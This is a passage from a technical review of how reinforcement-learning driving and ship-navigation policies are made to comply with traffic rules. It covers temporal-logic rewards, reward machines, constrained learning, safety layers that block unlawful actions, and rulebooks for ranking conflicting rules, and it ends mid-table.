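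Raising the penalty makes violations rarer, but it also makes the policy overly cautious. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a strong penalty for violations with a moderate reward for correct stops and an equal penalty for unnecessary ones. Policies can exploit a reward for stopping. Jaeger and colleagues found some that waited through green lights to collect the reward at the next red. The framework's rewards, which depended on distance in discrete steps, did not produce consistent compliance, so its designers added a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle ahead of the car that makes it stop more reliably.

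### Robustness as a graded reward

Robustness gives the policy partial credit for getting closer to compliance. If the required gap is 11.1 metres, widening the gap from 2 to 9 metres raises the score from −9.1 to −2.1, although the car is still breaking the rule. In 2023, Peiss and colleagues combined this kind of reward with a curriculum that moves from easier to harder tasks. Their network received the robustness as well as predicates such as "is cutting in" for pairs of vehicles.

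Summing robustness over a drive can give a higher return to a car that breaks a rule than to one that complies. Under the "always" operator, the robustness of a drive is its lowest value at any step, but the return in reinforcement learning is a sum. Suppose one car scores 0.2 at each of twelve steps, and a second scores 0.5 at ten steps and −0.5 at two. Without discounting, the first car's return is 2.4 and the second's is 4, even though only the second broke the rule. Counting only negative values prevents this, but the policy then gets no reward for keeping a margin and no signal that it is approaching the limit.

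Averaging over many drives has a similar effect. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) avoid maximizing expected robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* because very high scores on a few drives can outweigh violations of the formula on many others. For example, a policy with a robustness of 10 in four drives and −1 in six averages 3.4, while a policy that scores 1 in all ten drives never breaks the rule but averages only 1.

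Rules that depend on the past pose the hardest problem. Under the safe-distance rule, a driver has three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. In two scenes with identical positions and speeds and a gap that is too short, the driver is complying if the cut-in happened one second ago but not if it happened four seconds ago. The same state can therefore have different rewards, which breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. A critic given only positions and speeds can at best learn the average of the two cases. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can destabilize training or even make it diverge.

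One remedy is to add the past to the state. If five numbers describe each of five vehicles, three seconds of history in steps of 0.1 seconds add 750 numbers. This is manageable for a three-second rule, but each additional second of history adds another 250.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that stores only the part of the past that matters for the rule. From its starting state, it moves to a new state at each step depending on which predicates are true, and gives a reward that depends on the move. The policy observes the machine's state together with the traffic scene, so it can distinguish identical scenes whose histories differ in a way that matters for the rule.

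For the cut-in rule, three states are enough if the machine also has a clock. It starts in "normal". When a car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the machine moves to "grace" and starts the clock. If the gap recovers, the machine returns to "normal". If the clock passes three seconds first, the machine moves to "late" and subtracts a point at every step until the gap is large enough. Without a clock, the machine would need a separate grace state for each of the 30 time steps in those three seconds.

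Bozkurt and colleagues build such machines with clocks automatically from STL formulas. Their machine can be in several states at once, each with its own clock value, which helps when two cars cut in, one second apart. They prove that a policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the theorem doesn't cover policies with a lower reward. In simulated experiments, their policies satisfied the formulas more often than policies trained on robustness. The method accepts only present and future operators, so the safe-distance formula, which uses "once in the past", would need rewriting. *About Time* (2025) also trains policies with timed reward machines.

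A person can instead design the reward machine by hand and use short signal temporal logic (STL) formulas to trigger its transitions. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, one trigger for the motorway task is "a car has been in front and too close for ten steps". The researchers keep these formulas short because the robustness of a long formula provides little information until the drive is over. They can also run several machines in parallel and add up the rewards, using weights that the designer still has to choose.

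A policy rewarded for partial progress can get stuck partway through a task. The same researchers trained a simulated cart to balance a pole while moving first to region A and then to region B. The cart earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. In some of the ten training runs, the policy settled near A and collected about 800 points instead of 3,000. A second machine, which ended the attempt when the cart stayed on A's side too long, prevented this failure in all ten runs. A driving policy rewarded for stopping at a stop line and again for clearing the junction could similarly get stuck at the line.

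*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine with four states: keeping the lane or changing it, each with or without a safe distance. In the two safe states, the reward is the car's speed divided by a target speed. In the two unsafe states, it is zero. The target is normally the speed limit, but it drops to the speed of the vehicle ahead if that vehicle is near and a lane change would be unsafe. A car that waits behind a lorry therefore receives the full reward and has no incentive to force an overtaking manoeuvre. The current scene alone determines the state, so this reward machine, unlike some others for driving, has no memory and cannot represent a three-second grace period. Yan and colleagues also filter out unsafe actions.

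### A penalty weight learned during training

In the overtaking example at the start, the policy stopped taking a one-in-ten risk of a crash only when the penalty exceeded 30 points. A designer rarely knows such a threshold in advance. Constrained reinforcement learning searches for it during training. The designer sets a budget d for the expected cost of violations, J_C, and the algorithm maximizes the expected return J_R as long as J_C ≤ d. It does this by maximizing

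J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and updating the weight λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If violations exceed the budget, λ rises and the policy pays more for each one. If they stay below the budget, λ falls. This can lead to swings. Once λ is high enough to stop the risky overtaking, the cost drops below the budget, λ declines, and overtaking pays again.

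In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine this scheme with LTL monitors that assign a cost to each violation. They trained policies in CARLA for 100,000 steps with three random seeds, and the monitors added less than one percent to the training time.

| Training method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
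| PPO without constraints | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| LTL constraints, budget 0.02 | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| LTL constraints, budget 0.1 | 0.170 | 23.6% |
| Collision constraint only, loose budget | 0.193 | 26.9% |

The collision rate fell by 45 percent with the strict budget, but the results varied so much between seeds that the ranges overlap. None of the policies could drive a route. The method in the last row, which uses no temporal logic, did about as well on average as the best LTL version, but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The constraints included avoiding collisions, staying on the track and not crossing into another lane, so the experiment did not test compliance with traffic law.

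The policy with the strict budget also failed to meet it, with an average cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. The other version had a cost of 0.08, within its limit of 0.1, and λ had fallen to about zero by the end. A budget may therefore reflect the designer's intent more than the policy's behavior, so anyone evaluating such a system should also ask for the measured cost.

Under traffic law, the budget would normally be zero. Because the cost is never negative, λ can then never fall, and it keeps rising if even one violation in the training scenes is unavoidable. A budget above zero avoids this but allows a certain average rate of violations. Yan and colleagues note that such constraints can still permit violations, especially early in training or in traffic unlike the training scenes.

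The method also depends on how well its formulas capture the traffic rules. Zhang and colleagues give G(intersection → F green) as an example of a driving rule. This formula requires that whenever the car enters an intersection, a green light eventually follows, so a car that runs a red light still satisfies it once the light turns green.

### The foresight problem

Some violations become unavoidable several seconds before they happen. Suppose a car at 25 m/s is overtaking a lorry at 20 m/s and has to gain 40 metres before it can return to the right lane. This takes 8 seconds, during which the car covers 200 metres. If the sensors detect a no-overtaking sign 100 metres ahead, the car reaches the sign in 4 seconds and can gain only another 20 metres by then.

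A car already halfway past the lorry can just finish overtaking before the sign, but one that has gained only 15 metres has to drop back. Braking at 3 m/s², it can get behind the lorry before the sign, but by then it is doing about 9 m/s, which is dangerously slow on a motorway.

A planning horizon of 2 seconds covers only the next 50 metres. If the car is halfway past the lorry when it is 50 metres from the sign, holding its speed gains only 10 of the 20 metres it needs to finish passing. Braking at 3 m/s² doesn't help either, because the car reaches the sign after 2.3 seconds, having moved 3.5 metres further along the lorry. Only much harder braking would prevent the violation. Until the sign was 50 metres away, the planner rated every trajectory compliant because no violation fell within the horizon.

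A value function can extend the planner's view by estimating the rewards that come after the end of the plan. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step of 0.1 seconds, a penalty 2 seconds away counts for 82 percent of its full value, one 4 seconds away for 67 percent, and one 8 seconds away for 45 percent. If a reward arrives at every step, the planner's 2-second horizon covers 18 percent of the total weight.

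A value function cannot use information that is missing from the state. If the state does not include a sign 150 metres ahead, the policy cannot account for it when the car starts to overtake. Adding a map that lists the signs would help more than further training.

### A trained critic inside a motion planner

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, keep the critic of the actor-critic method but replace the actor, normally a neural network, with a conventional motion planner. The planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, discards those that the car cannot follow or that lead to a collision, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost includes −V(s) for the states s along the trajectory, where V is the critic's value estimate. This term favors trajectories through states with good prospects of compliance. The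 critic then learns from the robustness scores of the resulting drives.

The planner also produces drivable trajectories from the first step, whereas an untrained neural actor steers almost at random and soon leaves the road on a motorway. An engineer can inspect and adjust the planner's cost function.

Huang and colleagues trained critics for three rules:

- R_G1 is the safe-distance rule from the previous section.
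- R_I2 is the rule against driving faster than the traffic in the lanes to the left. The researchers dropped some of the original exceptions because their data lacked the necessary road features.
- R_I6 is new. It requires the car to stay in the rightmost lane where a no-overtaking sign applies.

R_I6 differs from the sign it represents. A car alone in the left lane violates the formula without overtaking anyone, and a car that passes slower traffic on the right satisfies it. Huang and colleagues chose the rightmost lane for "maximum compliance", which is a cautious reading of the sign, but a low score on R_I6 doesn't prove that a car overtook unlawfully.

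The researchers selected 100 scenarios from the highD recordings. None had a no-overtaking sign, so they placed one in each at a random position between 100 and 350 metres along the road. The planner computed 2-second trajectories and replanned every half second. Training ran for 20,000 steps per rule. The baseline was the same planner, but its cost function used the robustness of the current plan instead of the critic's estimate.

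Robustness alone was a poor reward near the destination. The car earned reward at every step and had fewer steps left as it approached the goal, so the critic assigned lower values to positions near the goal than to positions far away. The researchers corrected this by adding a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for robustness.

The clearest result came from a test with a sign at 300 metres, for which the researchers drew a map of the road coloured by how good each position was. For the baseline, positions in the left lane turned bad 50 metres before the sign, which was the detection range in this test. With the critic, positions began to turn bad about 70 metres before the sign, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 metres gives the car another 0.8 seconds, which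 it could use to gain another 4 metres in the lorry example.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky than the robustness score did, including positions to the side from which a vehicle might change lanes. The critic's estimates for R_I2 were unstable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the many vehicle interactions the rule involves. They suggest more data and longer training.

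The training curves are harder to interpret. For the safe-distance rule, the critic eventually predicted about 90 percent of the variation in returns, but over the same period the average reward per drive fell from about 300 to 150. The researchers suspect early overfitting. For R_I6, the average reward rose from near zero to about 300.

These maps and curves are the only evidence. They show that a critic can learn to anticipate a rule, but not how many violations this prevents, because there is no count of violations for either planner. Huang and colleagues rank the rules, with the safe distance first, the sign second and the speed of the left lane last. However, they trained a separate critic for each rule, so no experiment tested what happens when two rules conflict.

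### Fine-tuning a large model on Highway Code checks

Huang and colleagues use exact positions and speeds from recorded traffic, whereas *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera image. Its vision-language-action model turns an image and text into throttle and steering commands. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 20,000 examples from an automated driver in CARLA, then refined it with a reward for passing three checks from the UK Highway Code, written in first-order logic. The checks cover a speed suited to the conditions, the following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

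During refinement, the policy proposes four actions for each image. A second, unchanged vision model lists what is in the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian, and a program works out which checks apply. A simple model of vehicle motion projects where each action would lead. Each applicable check then scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if not, and the reward is

R = (average score) + 0.05 × (share of checks satisfied) − (squared distance from the expert's action)

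Because the reward averages over the applicable rules, each rule counts for less as more apply. Satisfying a rule is worth 2.05 points if it is the only one that applies, but 0.68 if three apply. Throttle ranges from 0 to 1, so releasing it where the expert pressed it fully loses 1 point, which is more than the policy would gain by satisfying one of three rules. With ten applicable rules, each would be worth about 0.2, so anyone who extends the design to more of the Highway Code would have to rebalance the reward.

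In tests on about 3,600 new images, the overall pass rate rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent. Dagda and colleagues compared three algorithms, which differ mainly in how they scale the rewards within a group of candidate actions. The algorithms' pass rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, less than the variation between training runs.

Results varied widely between rules, which the overall figure does not show. On the scale from −1 to +1, the speed score rose from 0.92 to 1. Most of the earlier failures came from icy roads, where the imitating policy passed only 43.6 percent of the time. The following-distance score rose only from 0.75 to 0.80. The paper does not report the counts behind these scores, but they are consistent with 20 violations before refinement and 16 after, among 158 images, which would be a very small sample.

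The imitating policy failed the give-way check every time it applied, and the best refined policy never failed it. The check is lenient, however, because it requires the car only to begin slowing down, not to stop before the crossing. Dagda and colleagues point out that the expert's own driving did not always comply with the rules, so a perfect imitator would have copied its violations.

To find out what each rule contributed, the researchers repeated the training, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time. The table gives the resulting violation rates.

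| Rules in the reward | Giving way | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without giving way | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that including a rule in training mainly improves the behaviour it describes. Their figures support this for following distance but not for giving way. Give-way violations rose to between 4 and 6 percent whichever rule was missing, and dropping the speed rule raised them almost as much as dropping the give-way rule. This is probably because slowing down helps satisfy all three rules. On straight roads, the best policy braked in 39 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for the other two, and accelerated in only 4 percent, so it may give way because it brakes more often in general.

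The experiment also included no run that continued training with the imitation term alone. Refinement still rewarded imitation, and the average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 percent, so some of the improvement in compliance may come from better imitation.

All of these tests were offline. The model predicted actions for recorded images but did not drive, so an error at one moment could not affect the next. The reward contains no term for reaching the destination, and an offline test cannot show whether a policy that brakes this often would get there. Dagda and colleagues name the reliance on recorded simulator data and the small number of rules as limitations, and plan tests in which the model drives. Those tests would also need a different way to measure compliance, because the study used the same checks to train and evaluate the policy. If the vision model misses a pedestrian, the check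 for giving way does not apply, so driving on is not counted as a violation in either training or testing.

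## Blocking actions that break the rules

A trained policy can pick an action that breaks a rule, no matter how large the penalty in its reward. A safety layer is a program between the policy and the vehicle that blocks such actions by passing on only those it has verified. The policy can remain a black box because the guarantee of compliance depends on this verification.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes what such checks have in common. A safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if the program can verify action a in traffic scene s, and 0 if it cannot. It may reject harmless actions, but it must never accept a dangerous one. An action passes only if every scene it could lead to offers at least one further action that passes, so a car that starts in a scene with a verified action always has a permitted move. This guarantee does not cover a car that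 starts in a scene with no verified action, which may be the case half a metre behind a lorry.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a policy on a motorway assigns a 50 percent probability to changing left, 30 percent to keeping its speed and 20 percent to braking. A fast car is coming up in the left lane, so the safety layer cannot verify the lane change.

Action masking removes the lane change before the policy chooses, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to one:

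π_masked(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π over all verified actions)

The probability of keeping speed rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent, and that of braking rises to 40 percent. Action replacement lets the policy choose an action first, then replaces it with a verified one if it is rejected. The replacement can be a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a verified action picked at random.

| Safety layer | Change left | Keep speed | Brake |
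|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement at random | 0% | 55% | 45% |

Action projection replaces a rejected action with the nearest verified one. It suits policies that output numbers, because actions like "change left" and "brake" have no obvious distance between them. For example, if the policy steers for a point 3.5 metres to the left, but moving more than 0.4 metres would conflict with the fast car, projection shortens the move to 0.4 metres.

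The choice among masking, replacement and projection matters most when the layer runs during training. PPO learns from actions drawn from its current policy. With masking, the vehicle performs the action the policy draws. With replacement or projection, the vehicle may perform a different action, and the designer has to decide which of the two to credit with the result. Suppose the policy chose to change left and the layer braked instead. If training credits the lane change, the policy learns that pulling out in front of fast traffic is fairly harmless. If training credits the braking, PPO has to learn from an action its policy did not choose. A common remedy is to credit the policy's choice but add a penalty whenever the layer overrides it.

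The layer also changes the data the policy learns from. Projection produces many actions at the edge of the safe set and few inside it. Replacing unsafe actions with braking produces a lot of braking. Masking doesn't change how the policy explores the permitted actions, but it requires checking every available action at every step, and the policy has little to learn from when only one or two actions are verified.

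In experiments with a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and that the extra penalty helped further. Neither task includes traffic, so these results are weak evidence for preferring replacement in a car.

Early work on safety layers already used temporal logic. One survey describes a 2018 method that turns linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas into an automaton and checks each action against it. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method works only in small environments such as a grid of squares, and not for ships and cars, whose positions and speeds are continuous.

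### Collision rules at sea

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) gets around this limit for ships. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) suit the purpose well because the open sea has no lanes, signs or pedestrians, and two motor vessels on a collision course are in one of three encounters: head-on, crossing or overtaking. A ship that has to give way must turn enough for the other crew to notice, and a ship with the right of way must hold its course and speed, which sailors call standing on.

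The formalization has five rules in temporal logic. With shortened names and the values from the experiment, the crossing rule reads:

G( persistent crossing ⟹ F[0, 130 s] crossing manoeuvre ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision possible )

A crossing is persistent if it would last for the next 60 seconds if both ships held their course and speed. The ego vessel must then perform the prescribed manoeuvre within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds from now, the ships must no longer be on a collision course. The head-on and overtaking rules have the same form. The fourth rule covers standing on. The fifth rule overrides the rest and requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

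Evaluating these formulas for every possible future would take too long, so the researchers built a statechart, a diagram of states with conditions for moving from one to the next. It has six states: no conflict, standing on, three kinds of giving way, and emergency. If the two ships would collide within the next 420 seconds at their present course and speed, the statechart moves to the state for that type of encounter. A giving-way state lasts until the ships are no longer on a collision course or an emergency begins. The statechart works like a reward machine, but it determines which actions the policy may take rather than its reward. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two encounter types can never apply at once and that the statechart follows all five rules in the right order of priority.

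**Detecting an emergency.** The emergency test applies set-based prediction to the other ship, assuming that it never exceeds 10 m/s (about 19 knots) and never accelerates, brakes or swerves by more than 0.045 m/s². After t seconds, the other ship can therefore be up to ½ × 0.045 × t² metres from where its present course would take it, which is 81 metres after one minute and 729 metres after three. The program adds that ship's length and width to get the region it could occupy. The statechart moves to the emergency state if holding course would bring the ego vessel into contact with this region within 180 seconds. A ship that stands on while the other fails to give way therefore has at least three minutes' warning.

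**Finding a lawful manoeuvre.** For ordinary encounters, the program assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed. It then builds manoeuvres from 40-second segments. The first segment must turn the ego vessel by at least 20 degrees, and the turn must be to the right in a head-on or crossing encounter. Turning at 0.012 radians per second for one segment changes the heading by about 28 degrees. The program simulates the turn and accepts it if the ships keep clear of each other, with a generous margin around the other vessel, and are no longer on a collision course at the end. Otherwise it adds another segment, in which the ego vessel either continues to turn or straightens out, with or without accelerating. Once the ship has straightened out, it repeats the same action until the manoeuvre ends, which limits the number of candidates. The search stops at the shortest length that yields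 an acceptable manoeuvre, or at 200 seconds if none does.

In an emergency, a dedicated controller takes over and uses one of three tactics. If the other ship is almost dead ahead and heading towards the ego vessel, the controller turns the ego vessel 90 degrees. If the other ship is approaching from behind and a short acceleration is certain to clear the danger, it accelerates. Otherwise, it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern.

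The mask on the policy follows directly from the statechart.

| Situation | What the policy may choose |
|---|---|
| No conflict | any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates |
| Standing on | hold course and speed |
| Giving way | a turn that begins an accepted manoeuvre, then a continuation of it |
| Emergency | nothing, because the emergency controller steers |

The policy therefore decides very little during an encounter. It mostly learns how to reach its destination before and after the layer restricts it.

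### The price in lost destinations

Close encounters between ships are rare in real traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 of them and set aside 30 percent for testing. They trained three kinds of policy with PPO, each with ten random seeds. The first received a penalty for collisions but no information about the rules, the second also had a COLREGs term in its reward, and the third had both that term and the mask. They then tested the first two again with the safety layer switched on after training. A second test used 49 encounters from ship-tracking data recorded off the US coast in January 2019.

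| Policy | Goal reached, built scenarios | Collisions, built | Violations per run, built | Goal reached, recorded traffic | Violations per run, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules in reward | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.75 |
| Rules in reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.82 |
| No rules in reward, layer added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| Rules in reward, layer added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
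| Trained with the mask | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

A failure to give way counts as one violation per encounter, but a failure to stand on counts as a new violation at every ten-second step. An average of 2.24 violations can therefore come from a single encounter in which the ship turned when it should have held its course.

Putting the rules in the reward reduced violations by only about 15 percent on the constructed scenarios and slightly increased them on recorded traffic. The collision rate of both unmasked policies stayed around 5 percent throughout training, although the penalty for a collision was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. The masked policy had no collisions or violations even during training, which would matter for training on a real ship.

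However, the policy with the blocking layer reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the policy with rules in its reward. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that its task is harder because the layer commits it to avoidance manoeuvres and restricts its exploration.

The drop from 90.7 to 47.6 percent probably has a different cause. A policy trained without the layer has learned its own way past other ships. When the layer forces it into a wide turn or hands control to the emergency controller, the ship ends up in positions that the policy rarely or never met in training, and the policy must then find a goal area of 400 by 60 metres from an unfamiliar angle. The other ship in these scenarios follows a fixed, nearly straight path and never gives way, so keeping course and speed often leads to an emergency. The emergency controller was in charge 10 percent of the time when the layer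 was added after training and 6 percent when the policy was trained with it. The researchers consider the unfamiliar positions a likely cause of the drop but did not test this. A simple test would be to train the policy a little longer with the layer switched on.

On recorded traffic, the same retrofit reduced performance by only 2.3 percentage points. These encounters were milder. The emergency controller was needed less than 2 percent of the time, so the policy mostly stayed in positions similar to those in its training. The masked policy did slightly worse than the retrofitted one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer who had tested only on recorded traffic would have concluded that a safety layer can be added after training with little loss of performance.

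### What the word "provable" covers

The proof shows that every action the mask allows complies with the formalized rules, given several assumptions:

- There are only two ships. With three, a ship may have to stand on for one and give way to another, and COLREGs do not settle which duty comes first. Almost every road scene involves more than two vehicles.
- The ego vessel knows the other ship's position, heading and speed without error.
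- The other ship stays within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. A ship doing 22 knots could be outside the predicted region.
- No collision rule applies at the start.
- The formulas express the law correctly. One definition in the paper shows how easily this can fail. According to the text, an emergency is over only when the ships are more than a minimum distance apart, but the printed formula requires them to be at most that far apart. This is probably a misprint, but a proof based on the printed formula would be just as valid.
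- The ship can satisfy the rules together. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the times and distances by hand so that encounters are detected early enough for a lawful manoeuvre. They have no proof that one always exists.

The proof does not cover collision avoidance. COLREGs require a ship in an emergency to minimize the risk but do not define what that means, so the researchers could not verify the emergency controller. No collisions occurred in testing, but that is little evidence of safety in situations rarer than those tested.

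### Collision shields for cars

The same research group had already used set-based prediction in a safety layer for road driving four years earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) trained policies on the highD motorway recordings. The policy chooses between changing left, changing right and staying in its lane. For each option, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and appends full braking to each. An option passes if one of its trajectories avoids every position the other vehicles could reach and leaves the car in a state from which it can remain safe. If no option passes, a verified cruise control keeps the car in its lane.

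The regions grow quickly at motorway speed. If the car ahead can brake or accelerate at 10 m/s², its possible positions span 10 metres after one second and 73 metres after 2.7 seconds. These regions leave little free road in dense traffic, and the researchers concede that their policies drove more cautiously than human drivers in those conditions.

Assuming that other drivers obey some of the rules shrinks the regions. The lane-changing study, for example, assumes that no one reverses on a motorway. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, use formalized traffic rules in this way and also predict the movements of road users who may be hidden from view. Each assumption gives the car more room, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who break the assumed rule, such as someone driving the wrong way.

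The policies trained with the layer caused no collisions, while the two types of network trained without it had collision rates of 0.8 and 1.3 percent. The policies trained with the layer also reached their goal less often, in 75.4 percent of scenarios instead of 97.1 percent for the first type of network and 87.5 percent instead of 95.0 percent for the second. The collision figures exclude crashes that the ego vehicle did not cause, because the recorded cars cannot react to it.

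Krasowski and colleagues also tested adding the layer to policies trained without it and removing it from policies trained with it. Policies that gained the layer still reached the goal 87 percent of the time, as often as the best policy trained with it. Policies that lost it collided in 23 and 27 percent of scenarios, because the layer had kept them out of danger during training and they had not learned to avoid collisions themselves. A car with such a policy must not drive without the layer, even for the second it takes a crashed program to restart.

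Training with the layer took a third as many steps, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training was about 16 times slower overall. Each step takes longer because the layer has to compute trajectories for every option, not only for the one the policy would have picked.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extend the approach to city traffic with a layer that checks lane changes and intersection crossings.

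Projection does not limit the agent to a handful of options. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) compute all the positions a car could reach with any permitted steering and acceleration, and track which inputs lead to each position. Where this region overlaps with a predicted position of another vehicle, they can identify the inputs that would cause a collision. An optimizer then finds the collision-free input closest to the one the agent chose, in 0.043 seconds on average.

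In 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, the policy collided ten times without this shield and never with it. The goal-reaching rate rose slightly, from 95.35 to 96.25 percent, although the policy had not trained with the shield. Adding a safety layer after training lowered this rate by 43 percentage points for the ships in built scenarios and by about 8 to 10 points for the lane changes, but did not lower it here. The vehicles and tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the earlier explanation. Projection changes an action as little as possible, so the car stays close to situations seen in training. The policy also rarely crashed without the shield, which left little to correct.

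In the driving test, the shield's guarantee covers only the next 0.8 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time but needs 45 metres to stop when braking at 10 m/s², so a collision with a stationary queue can become unavoidable before the shield detects the queue. Kochdumper and colleagues propose either adding a fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no solution or requiring every plan to end at a safe standstill.

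All of these road layers mainly prevent collisions. The lane-changing policies also always kept the safe distance in the tests, but the study's formula requires only 9.6 metres between two cars travelling at 30 m/s, even less than the 11.1 metres under the motorway rule. A car using any of these layers could still run a red light on an empty road.

### Traffic rules in road layers

Some masks encode traffic rules. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews one that forbids overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic, and another that enforces speed limits and bans illegal turns. A program can mostly check compliance with such rules from the current scene. Delavari and colleagues' own masks instead limit how far the steering can change in one step, which speeds up training.

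A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no road study that enforces temporal-logic rules on a reinforcement-learning policy as strictly as the ship study does. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. use such rules on roads, but only as costs. The closest match is *SanDRA*, but its driving decisions come from a large language model.

The language model, GPT-4o in the driving tests, receives a description of the scene and ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". A program turns each pair into a formula. "Decelerate", for example, becomes G(a < −0.2 m/s²). The program combines this formula with three German traffic rules: the safe distance (R_G1), the ban on unnecessary braking (R_G2) and the speed limit (R_G3). It then computes all the states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and the three rules. If there are no such states at any point in the planning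 horizon, the program rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three pairs fail, the car brakes. The check takes 0.03 seconds on average, compared with more than five seconds for GPT-4o's answer.

The tests covered three levels of motorway traffic in highway-env, with 30 runs of 30 steps at each level. The table compares the versions with set-based prediction.

| Check | Runs without collision | Steps that met all three rules | Distance travelled | Share of steps with emergency braking |
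|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 100% | 13 to 17 of 30 | 86 to 114 m | 4 to 8% |
| Collisions and traffic rules | 100% | 20 to 21 of 30 | 70 to 86 m | 26 to 27% |

Adding the rules helped, but the car still broke at least one of them about a third of the time. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had no lawful action at the start and had to brake first. The layer's guarantee of lawful driving is also weaker than its guarantee against collisions, because it checks for collisions against every position the other vehicles could reach but checks the traffic rules only against their most likely paths.

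In a recorded German city scene, the rules could not all hold. The car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s behind another vehicle. Slowing down in its lane was collision-free, even under set-based prediction. However, the car was going too fast to restore the safe distance by braking gently, and R_G2 forbids braking hard without a reason. In *SanDRA*, the only accepted reason is that the fail-safe plan has taken over. The layer therefore rejected hard braking that would have restored the safe distance, found no other lawful option, and brought the car to a standstill. Because the layer joins the rules with "and", it could not give up the less important one.

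## Ranking rules that conflict

In the German city scene, *SanDRA* stopped the car because its rules on safe distance and braking conflicted. If safe distance had ranked above gentle braking, the car could have braked hard, restored the gap and driven on.

That conflict comes partly from the formula, since a court might accept a dangerously short gap as a compelling reason to brake hard. Other conflicts would remain no matter how carefully someone wrote the formulas. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two from real traffic. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would defend putting a rider's life above lane keeping, but it is harder to justify putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A written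 order of priorities would at least show whether anyone had intended that ranking.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a format for such an order, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. The paper defines a rule as a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the seconds spent above the limit, or those seconds multiplied by the largest excess. For a rule in temporal logic, the number can be zero if the robustness is positive, and otherwise the robustness without its minus sign.

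A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, here the transitive relation "ranks at least as high as". Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. For any two rules, one can outrank the other, they can tie, or they can be unranked relative to each other. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), the two common methods are special cases of a rulebook. A weighted sum gives all rules the same rank, and a strict ranking leaves no pair tied or unranked. The ship rules in the previous section were strictly ranked, with the emergency rule on top.

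The order of the rules determines how to compare trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind an obstacle and has four options.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
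|---|---|---|---|---|
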